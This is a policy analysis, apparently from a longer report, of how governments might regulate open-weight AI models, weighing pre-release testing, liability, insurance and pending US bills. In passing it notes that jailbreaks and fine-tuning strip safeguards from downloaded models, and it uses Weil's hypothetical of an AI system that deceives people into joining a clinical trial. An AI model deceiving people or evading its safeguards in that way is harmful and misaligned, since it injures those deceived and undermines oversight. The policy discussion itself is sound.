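Federal policy has since gone back and forth. President Trump abolished a pre-release safety review in January 2025 and revived it by executive order in June 2026, according to PPC Land. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that month that the White House still distrusted strict requirements for companies. In August a writer for Tech Policy Press urged the government to extend its risk review to open-weight models. By September senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

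*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the administration was in effect requiring approval before developers could release advanced models. A White House task force had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. By contrast, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for publishing weights, which would legally protect developers who meet its terms.

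### When a test amounts to a ban

Amodei says he does not want a ban, but he does want all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, which is whether a model reliably does what its developers intend.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, was unconvinced by that claim. The headline continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He expects open-weight models to become basic infrastructure for new software, as the Linux operating system did for the internet. He argues that if America restricts them, developers will build on foreign models instead.

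Whether a test works as a ban depends on what the developer has to prove. Suppose the developer must show that nobody could make the model dangerous by altering it. The developer of an open-weight model can't point to control over access, as the developer of a closed model can, so it would fail whenever the model had a dangerous ability for someone to unlock. If the developer also had to show that it could monitor users or switch the model off, even a harmless open-weight model would fail.

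Critics raised this objection in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, an essay from the research company Answer.AI, argued that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models, but that a version that did cover them would block all large open-source models. The magazine *Reason* added that developers would keep models closed to avoid liability for what strangers did with modified copies. The governor vetoed the bill.

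Cost could have the same effect. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, a company that had spent $1 billion on training would hardly notice, but a university laboratory might give up.

Amodei's answer is to test only the most capable models. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt weaker ones, including those from start-ups and universities. With such a threshold, most open-weight models could be released untested, and a capable model could pass if it lacked the dangerous ability even with its safeguards removed. A model that had the ability would fail, and the test would indeed ban its release. Masnick's complaint is strongest if the best open-weight models are the ones that fail.

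The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill whose sponsors circulated a discussion draft in early December 2026, raises the same question. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of three bills that would let the US government block dangerous models. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the standards required a developer to keep control of every copy, the act would ban capable open-weight models without mentioning them. Liability could have a similar effect if it extended to copies that other people had altered.

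In a press release from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill's sponsors describe its emergency power to stop a model as "targeted" and limited to serious and immediate danger. One of them, Celeste Maloy, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. Developers of open-weight models could do that if it means testing what the models can do. The government has not yet written the standards, so it is too early to call the bill a ban.

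### Late punishment and undeterred offenders

Punishment comes too late to help a victim who has died. A defender of free release can reply that the threat of prison deters crime, and that police can act before a crime is completed. Most legal systems punish attempts and conspiracies, so someone who buys equipment to make a pathogen for an attack may go to prison before anyone falls ill. But the police have to learn of the plan first, and someone who works alone with a model on their own computer leaves few clues.

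The threat of prison also won't deter everyone. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and the threat stops 99 per cent of them, leaving ten. Banks can refund the victims of ten fraudsters while the police look for the culprits, but if the ten are trying to start a pandemic, only one of them has to succeed. The threat also does little to deter people whose own government protects them.

Restrictions on release miss some offenders too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors, and a foreign intelligence service can build its own model or steal one. This argument applies less to amateurs who could not make a weapon without help. They depend on what other people publish, so blocking a release might stop them even if the threat of prison would not.

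For this reason, Buytaert would make an exception and let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with existing tools, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

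Anyone who accepts Buytaert's exception must also accept some testing before release, because otherwise nobody would know which models the exception covers. The remaining disagreement with Amodei is mostly about who runs the tests and how much evidence a government needs before it blocks a model.

### Commercial interests on both sides

The letter's signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, so wider adoption could raise its sales, as Shepard (2026) observed in Fortune. Huxiu's *35家公司联名* ("35 companies sign jointly", 2026) argues that chip makers, cloud companies and application developers compete with one another but all fear that a few laboratories could dictate prices and control customers' data if all AI work had to go through their paid services.

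Closed developers have an interest in the opposite result, although OpenAI signed the letter. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed laboratories stood to benefit from the extra scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that the warnings came just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding the American laboratories' commercial lead.

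Amodei denies that he ever sought protection from competition, and the tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models. Critics have seen a commercial motive both when Anthropic asked for stricter rules and when it asked for looser ones. When Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, Hashim (2026) called it far too weak in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and blamed the company's business interests.

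A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Since most of the harm falls on people other than the companies on either side, legislators should get their estimates of it from people who sell neither chips nor access to models.

### Which harms punishment can handle

Punishing misuse works well for phishing fraud, as long as banks refund the victims. It also works for many sexual deepfakes, because the maker is often someone the victim knows, such as a classmate, so the police know where to start looking. Regulating use works well for biased lending, because the bank is easy to find.

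Punishment is poorly suited to ransomware attacks on hospitals, because patients' safety depends more on the hospital's precautions than on a later conviction. It may do little about an attack on a power grid if the attacker works for a foreign state, and it is almost useless once an engineered pandemic has begun.

This view also fails to cover accidents. When a flawed model makes shops overcharge their customers, there is no criminal to punish. A rule on use could make each shop refund its own customers, but the shops may have had no practical way to find the flaw. The developer had a better chance of finding it before release, but it would owe nothing under a law that punishes only misuse.

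## The view that developers should pay for the harm

If the developer of that billing model had to repay the overcharged customers, it would have a reason to look for the flaw before release. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a flaw that would cost customers $50 million. The test saves customers $5 million on average, but a developer that bears none of their losses is $1 million better off skipping it. If the developer had to cover those losses, running the test would save it $4 million on average, after the cost of the test.

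Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants liability to be the main tool of AI policy. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that its key advantage is that nobody in government has to know which test to run. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, so Weil would let them work out the precautions and make them pay for the harm when the precautions fail.

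### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the shoppers would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger.

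The choice matters most for risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil argues that a victim suing for negligence must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and that courts do not count "don't release the model" as one. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If he is right, a court could find that publishing a model's weights was itself negligent, even if the developer had tested the model thoroughly.

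Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose a developer gives its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a diagnostic tool that misdiagnoses a patient. If the developer had to pay for the university's mistake, it might stop sharing weights with universities, and patients elsewhere would lose good diagnostic tools. Weil would make developers pay for all the harm and reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful requests that carry some legal risk. Only a subsidy for particular abilities would do that, and he doubts that any legislature will create one. This objection is especially strong for open weights, since most people who benefit from a free model pay its developer nothing.

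### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules imposed beforehand. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

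A company usually knows its own business better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. An open-weight developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, but it knows much less about what strangers will do with the copies. An intelligence agency may know more than the developer about who is trying to build a weapon. Liability can also discourage a developer from learning about the risk. If its tests show that a model can help with biological weapons, victims' lawyers can use the test report as evidence against it. Because of this problem, Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check how developers investigate risks, whichever liability rule the courts apply.

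The case for regulation is stronger when a developer could not pay for the harm it causes, and even a rich company could not pay if the harm were large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage, and who can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of this table show what each programme would cost society and the developer under strict liability, calculated as the price of the programme plus the average loss.

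| Safety programme | Price | Chance of the disaster | Cost to society | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society, but the developer will choose the basic one, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, since a careful developer owes nothing. This is true if the courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then escape liability for $50 million, which is less than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. But if the courts insist on the comprehensive programme, escaping liability would cost the developer $200 million, and it will go back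 to the basic one.

Shavell's remaining reason for regulation is that a company may never be sued. When an attacker uses an open-weight model, the developer has no record of what he typed, as a closed service would, so victims may be unable to show which model he used, or that he used one at all. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, which is riskier but leaves victims with less evidence.

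For the great majority of models, liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to examine harmless models too. This advantage shrinks if the regulator examines only a few very capable models each year.

Liability works reasonably well for an open-weight billing model, because the loss is modest, the shops know which model they installed, and the developer could have found the flaw. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, the developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might never be sued, and both are strong reasons for regulation. Shavell expected societies to use liability and regulation together.

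### Weil's proposal

Weil thinks changes to liability law could deal with much of this. He set out his plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and defended it in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

He would start by making developers of advanced AI strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, and the required amount would rise with the model's dangerous abilities. The insurer would consider the abilities a developer expected before training and those it measured before deployment. A developer could not go ahead unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to cover itself.

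Weil's plan also covers disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Since no court could collect the damages afterwards, developers would pay for the risk in smaller cases that could have been much worse. In those cases, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into joining it. The drug causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which has an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that would give each another $20 million.

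That sum makes the developer account for the whole risk only if it was certain that such a lawsuit would come. If the chance was one in ten, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. In general, the damages for each incident should equal the expected cost of the catastrophe divided by the expected number of incidents that lead to a successful suit.

An invented example shows how quickly this grows. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is:

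$10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $10 million

Suppose also that the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller incident of the same kind, which the developer could pay for. To make the developer count the full $10 million in advance, the court would have to add punitive damages of:

$10 million ÷ 1/1,000 = $10 billion

A few of the largest technology companies could pay $10 billion, but a start-up, a university or a non-profit laboratory could not. Weil told Filan that existing insurance policies tend to have limits of about $10 billion. If the developer had only $1 billion, it would count only $1 million of the $10 million risk. Weil's method makes developers pay after an incident rather than after a catastrophe nobody could pay for, but most developers could not pay that amount either.

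Open weights increase the punitive damages required. If victims could trace only one incident in ten to the model, courts would have to award $100 billion in each successful case. The method works better when small incidents are common. If the chance of a traceable incident were one in ten, the punitive damages would be $100 million, which many more developers could afford.

Weil would apply these damages only to some accidents, and courts would award more if preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Otherwise a developer might train its model to avoid minor failures without reducing the larger danger. He has also suggested paying part of the money into a fund for AI safety, which would reduce the windfall to victims.

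### Catastrophes without a warning

The threat of Weil's punitive damages for near misses will not influence developers who do not expect any near misses, as he accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024). He hopes compulsory insurance would fill some of the gap, because an insurer has to set a price before anything has gone wrong.

A pandemic is a hard case for this view even if there are warnings. If police arrest someone who has used an open-weight model to plan the release of a pathogen, that is a clear near miss. But nobody has fallen ill, so there is no injured person to sue the developer and no case in which a court could award damages.

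A warning is also less useful after an open release. The developer of the clinical-trial system could shut it down after the first lawsuit, but an open-weight developer would pay the damages while copies of the model remained on other people's computers, where they could still cause the catastrophe.

### Limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly, and an ordinary developer has done neither. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, since the damages would be meant to correct incentives. He admits there is no precedent for basing the amount on a disaster that never happened.

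The constitutional limit is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that due process seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. Under a nine-to-one limit, a court could award $10 billion in punitive damages only if the actual harm exceeded $1.1 billion. Weil says some precedents support higher multiples. But no state legislature can override the Constitution, so his plan may depend on persuading the Supreme Court.

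Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it differ by large factors. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate and have to make it earlier, before a failure has shown something about the system's dangers. He thinks juries need not be accurate in each case as long as their estimates are not consistently too high or too low. This is a fair answer for a large company with many products, but a small developer that faced one $10 billion verdict would go bankrupt whether the correct figure was $5 billion or $20 billion.

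### After someone else has altered the model

Suppose one company publishes a model, another fine-tunes it, and a third sells a product that injures someone. Weil told Filan that the victim could potentially sue all three. In many states the victim could collect the whole sum from any one company, which could then recover shares from the others. This helps victims, but the developer with the most money may pay first for harm caused by changes it did not make.

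Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama model to build a biological weapon. He thinks the connection would be too remote for a court to do so if Chinese laboratories learned from Llama and a worried OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe system of its own. He concludes that this gap in liability may justify some direct regulation of open-source AI.

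Even a closer connection can be hard to prove. Ramakrishnan expects judges to relax the rules of proof for victims who have strong evidence of carelessness, as they have done in cases about asbestos and missing safety warnings. He quotes a 1998 ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi, which held that a jury may conclude that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. A hospital hit by a cyberattack could use this rule against a developer that carelessly published a model with strong hacking abilities, but it would probably still need some evidence that the attacker had used that model.

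Supporters of open weights object that this uncertainty affects open developers more than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed developers can more easily comply with vague liability rules because they control how people use their models. But if open release creates more risk, a rule that charges for risk should cost open developers more. The objection is sound where the extra cost arises because courts disagree about what reasonable care means, since a developer cannot reduce that cost by making its model safer.

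### Developers abroad and developers without money

An American court can order a foreign developer to pay, but may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets in the United States. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he concedes that this may not be feasible. Without such a treaty, liability would burden American open-weight developers more than Moonshot, and American users could still download the foreign model.

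A developer that gives its model away may have no income to pay damages or insurance premiums. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI from liability to encourage its growth, but accepts that openness may increase misuse. This narrow exemption would not cover Kimi K3, for instance, because Moonshot withheld the training data and sells access to the model.

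Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects any exemption from liability based on openness. Choi compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over the harm they did. A charity hospital that carelessly injures a patient now has to pay, even if the treatment was free. Choi's argument for a duty to take care is persuasive, since an injury is just as bad when the model that caused it was free. But a careful university laboratory with no revenue might be unable to buy compulsory insurance, in which case the requirement would ban it from releasing its model.

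How often this happened would depend on how closely the required insurance matched a model's dangerous capabilities. A laboratory that published a translation model should need little or no insurance. If a free model were both risky and very useful, a government or donor could pay the premium, and their willingness to do so would show whether they thought the benefits were worth the price.

### Compulsory insurance and the state

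Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, make it bear part of each loss and refuse to cover it unless it follows safety rules. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects a broad requirement to insure against everyday AI risks to do little good. He recommends requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only that developer, because the developer would still bear the risk.

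Most of an insurer's ways to influence a developer depend on a continuing relationship. It can tell the developer of a closed model to tighten its monitoring next month or lose its cover. After an open release, cancelling the policy would not remove any copies of the model. The insurer would have to set a premium before release that covered years of misuse by strangers, so its strongest influence would come from refusing to insure the release at all.

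Nuclear power is the usual model for risks too large for private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability is capped there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. The scheme provides money for victims and gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors.

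Weil opposes copying the cap on nuclear liability for AI. He argues that the law can reasonably limit what a reactor's owner owes because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to do the same for highly capable AI, he says, so its developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In the invented example, a $16 billion cap would cover 0.16 per cent of the $10 trillion loss, and taxpayers or the victims would bear the rest.

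A state insurer could avoid this by charging developers for the part of the risk above the cap. In the invented example, the full premium would be about $10 million, payable at release. Far more developers could afford that than a $10 billion judgment, and the state would collect it whether or not a near miss occurred. But an official would have to estimate the chance of harm in advance, which liability was supposed to spare the government from doing. If the true chance were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the premium should have been $10 billion.

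Tran asks why the public should cover a private company's risk. Governments do so for vaccines, which protect people other than the patient, but AI less clearly provides a similar public good. Supporters of open weights can answer this better than closed developers can, because anyone may use open weights. A state fund could at least pay survivors promptly.

### What the bills say about released weights

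Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, fits released weights poorly because it covers only products that someone sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release may count as commercial if the developer uses it to promote another part of its business, but a release with no commercial motive almost certainly does not. Negligence law can apply to both kinds of release. Extending product liability to every free release could make a hobbyist liable for putting a published model into a free app. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, makes a similar distinction. It covers software but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

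Several American bills would go further. The strictest on open weights is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a draft for state legislatures to adopt from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, and it exempts universities.

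A court would have to decide which of two clauses governs an open release. One contains the five-year limit, which looks like a concession to open developers, since someone might misuse a downloaded copy decades later. The other has no such limit and makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, even if the harm was unforeseeable.

The same group's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat the most advanced models as products. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and so caused the harm, unless the developer should have known that its release would make such changes possible. Developers know that people strip safeguards from open-weight models, so this defence would rarely help open-weight developers. The bill would also apply to future harm from models already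 in circulation. A closed developer could limit its liability by withdrawing an old model, but an open-weight developer would have no way to do so.

A broader proposal in Congress, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced, would make developers strictly liable for defective AI systems that are unreasonably dangerous. It too has an exception for substantial modifications, but only those that the developer did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from whoever deployed the system. An American company that built a product on a flawed Chinese model might then have to pay for the harm the flaw caused. This would protect the company's customers and make companies choose models more carefully, but it would do little about a criminal who deploys the model himself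 and has no money.

The Vermont General Assembly's *liability standards for developers and deployers of artificial intelligence systems* (2026) is a bill that uses a negligence standard. It covers models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. Victims would have to show that a practical safer design existed. The way the developer released the model counts as part of its design, so a victim could argue that the developer should have kept the model closed. The bill would allow the developer to reply that this would have made the model much less useful to a clinic that needs to run it locally. Developers that test their models, reduce foreseeable risks and disclose what they find would start with a presumption in their favour.

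An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers instead. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit lawsuits over disasters about as large as those covered by the strict-liability bill, provided the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. This would remove the threat of damages for merely careless releases when the harm is greatest.

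None of the four bills that would make developers pay requires them to carry insurance, so victims could win in court and still collect very little.

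## The view that models should be tested and only dangerous ones blocked

Testing a model before release can prevent harm, so that no one has to sue or pay compensation afterward. If a regulator finds that a model would let an amateur shut down hospitals, it can block the release of its weights while still allowing the many models that could never do this. Some AI companies and members of both American parties support the idea, but they disagree about who should run the tests and how bad the results must be to block a release.

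### Choosing which models to test

Under this view, the law sets a threshold, requires tests for models above it and allows developers to publish only those that pass. Weaker models are exempt, mainly because testing is expensive. If developers published 1,000 models in a year and a full set of tests cost $5 million per model, testing all of them would cost $5 billion, most of it spent on harmless models such as those for translation. Testing only the 20 most capable would cost $100 million.

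Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it, so the threshold has to rely on something easier to measure. Legislators usually choose the amount of computation used in training, sometimes together with the developer's revenue or spending. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, used all three, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of its sponsors.

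Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of an open-weight model, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little. The amount of computation used in training can also be a poor guide. Anthropic says that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, takes far less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. A distilled model could therefore fall below the computation threshold while being nearly as capable as the models above it.

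The July bill would have let the official in charge raise its thresholds so that it covered only developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk. But as training becomes more efficient, a regulator may need to lower a computation threshold instead. Giving models just below the threshold a short, cheap screening test would also catch some of the dangerous ones that the threshold misses.

### Anthropic's case for testing

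In July 2026, Dario Amodei denied that he wanted a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". His main argument is that a ban would not stop the people he worries about. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. That government could train its model in secret and give it only to its army, so it hardly matters whether Chinese companies also publish weights. Amodei also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He accepts that open weights may be riskier in these cases, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals.

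This is a strong argument against banning the use of a model that is already public, but it doesn't work against a ban on publication, which would keep the weights from criminals as well. Amodei responds to the proposed publication ban by arguing that tests should establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether their developers can reduce the danger, instead of lawmakers deciding in advance. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as one possible way to make open weights safer.

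The tests have to come before release because of harms like a pandemic. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He considers even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, a best case.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. If only American developers had to pass, an attacker could download an untested model from somewhere else. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since a pandemic would kill Chinese people too. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, partly because they make it harder for developers beyond the reach of US law to train dangerous models. Until there is an international agreement on testing, a domestic test protects people mainly from domestic releases, which is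 still useful if an American developer would otherwise have published the most dangerous model available.

### How the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework measures risk

Amodei wants open and closed models to take the same tests, but Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should need a better result to pass. Their November 2026 framework is a guide for developers rather than a law, and it covers only open-weight models that rival the most capable models in existence. It leaves out the risk that people lose control of a model, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

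Under the framework, developers should consider four dimensions of risk together. One is the deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and under what controls. A closed model usually runs on a service with the same rules and monitoring for everyone, while people may run an open-weight model in a hospital, in a bank or at home, under any country's laws.

Another dimension is the threat source, or whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This includes accidents and faults in the model as well as attackers. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model by their resources:

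- ordinary users, who rely on jailbreaks and other tools that somebody else has published
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build other software around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power match those of a developer

A closed developer can try to admit some of these people and exclude others. Publishing the weights admits all of them at once.

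Enabling capability, the next dimension, is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Tse and colleagues advise developers to look for bottlenecks, the abilities without which an attack would fail. For example, someone might find instructions in a library for growing a pathogen but not know why their first attempts failed. A model that could diagnose the mistakes would matter much more than one that could only repeat the instructions.

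Developers can judge a closed model with its safeguards working, but they have to judge an open-weight model by the worst version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it. Asking the released version dangerous questions gives only a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve, because the model may have knowledge that it refuses to share. Testers therefore need the weights, so that they can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Nobody with access only to Moonshot's service could have tested Kimi K3 this way.

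The remaining dimension is societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. A country is more resilient, for instance, if companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, or if its hospitals have good computer security. Open weights can also improve resilience by helping defenders.

A release crosses the risk threshold when the deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging these three dimensions together instead of setting a pass mark for each. The same model can therefore be acceptable in a society with strong defences and unacceptable in one without them.

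That is reasonable for a closed service, because the developer can offer it in some countries and not others, but published weights can be copied to any country. If the developer judges resilience by the least protected country, few capable models will pass. If it judges by its own country, people elsewhere will face a risk that nobody has assessed for them. A developer in Beijing or San Francisco is likely to overlook third parties such as a hospital with old computers and no security staff in a poor country.

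### Why open weights need a lower threshold

A threshold here is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must withhold a model, so a lower threshold is stricter. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open-weight models because a closed developer's controls prevent some misuse, and a downloaded model has no such controls.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to attack a hospital, and a regulator will tolerate an average of one successful attack. A closed service identifies and stops 95 per cent of them, leaving 50. The model can then give each of those 50 people a 2 per cent chance of success, because 50 × 0.02 = 1. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can try, and the model must give each of them no more than a 0.1 per cent chance:

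1,000 × 0.001 = 1

The open-weight model would have to be one-twentieth as helpful to attackers to carry the same risk. If the closed service stopped only half of the attackers, the open-weight model would have to be half as helpful. How much safer the open-weight model should be therefore depends on how well closed services stop attackers in practice. Tse and colleagues also think the threshold for open weights might rise over time if outside users find and report threats that the developer missed.

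If the aim is to expose third parties to no more risk from open models than from closed ones, open models need a lower threshold. Some critics of regulation would call this discrimination against open models, and they would be right if the aim were to treat the two kinds of product alike.

### Green, yellow and red

Once developers have assessed a model, they place it in one of three zones, and the zone decides what happens to the weights.

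| Zone | What the developer has found | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even in versions that others have maliciously altered | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Stage the release, limit access to vetted users, or offer the model as a service while considering the weights |
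| Red | The model crosses a red line, an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable in a field such as biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. A closed developer can keep a yellow model on the market indefinitely by checking its customers and filtering their requests. These measures don't work on downloaded copies, and safety training, the main protection left, is often easy to remove. A yellow model therefore needs to stay closed unless its developer can make it green first. A developer that publishes a model and later decides it was red can only help other people defend themselves.

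Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI worried that people could use the model for harm as well as good, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through an API, which lets other software use the model over the internet. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

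Until that last step, Z.AI controlled every copy and could still have cancelled publication. Its partners could therefore look for dangerous abilities beforehand, which is much better than discovering problems after publication. But Z.AI helped to write the framework, so this is a company's account of its own conduct, and Z.AI also decided when the evaluations were complete. A staged release works as a safety test only if a bad enough result would stop the final stage. Without a published standard for what counts as bad enough, outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped publication.

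The framework also lets developers weigh added risk against added benefit. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because some tolerate more risk than others. This is a problem because third parties bear most of the risk. A developer with a high tolerance can put its model in the green zone and leave other people exposed.

### Three bills in Congress

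Many American campaigners want the government to make that decision instead. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by the companies, and for mandatory audits by independent evaluators (ARI, 2026).

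Three bills before Congress would do some or all of this. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced AI. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

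| Bill | Who tests the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | An order from the Commerce Secretary if the model seems unacceptably dangerous; binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need before release |

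The bills differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. MONITOR keeps an advanced model unpublished until officials approve it, while FRONTIER lets developers publish unless the government intervenes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July version, called FRONTIER a "visibility bill at heart" because most of it concerned audits and reporting, though it also included an emergency power.

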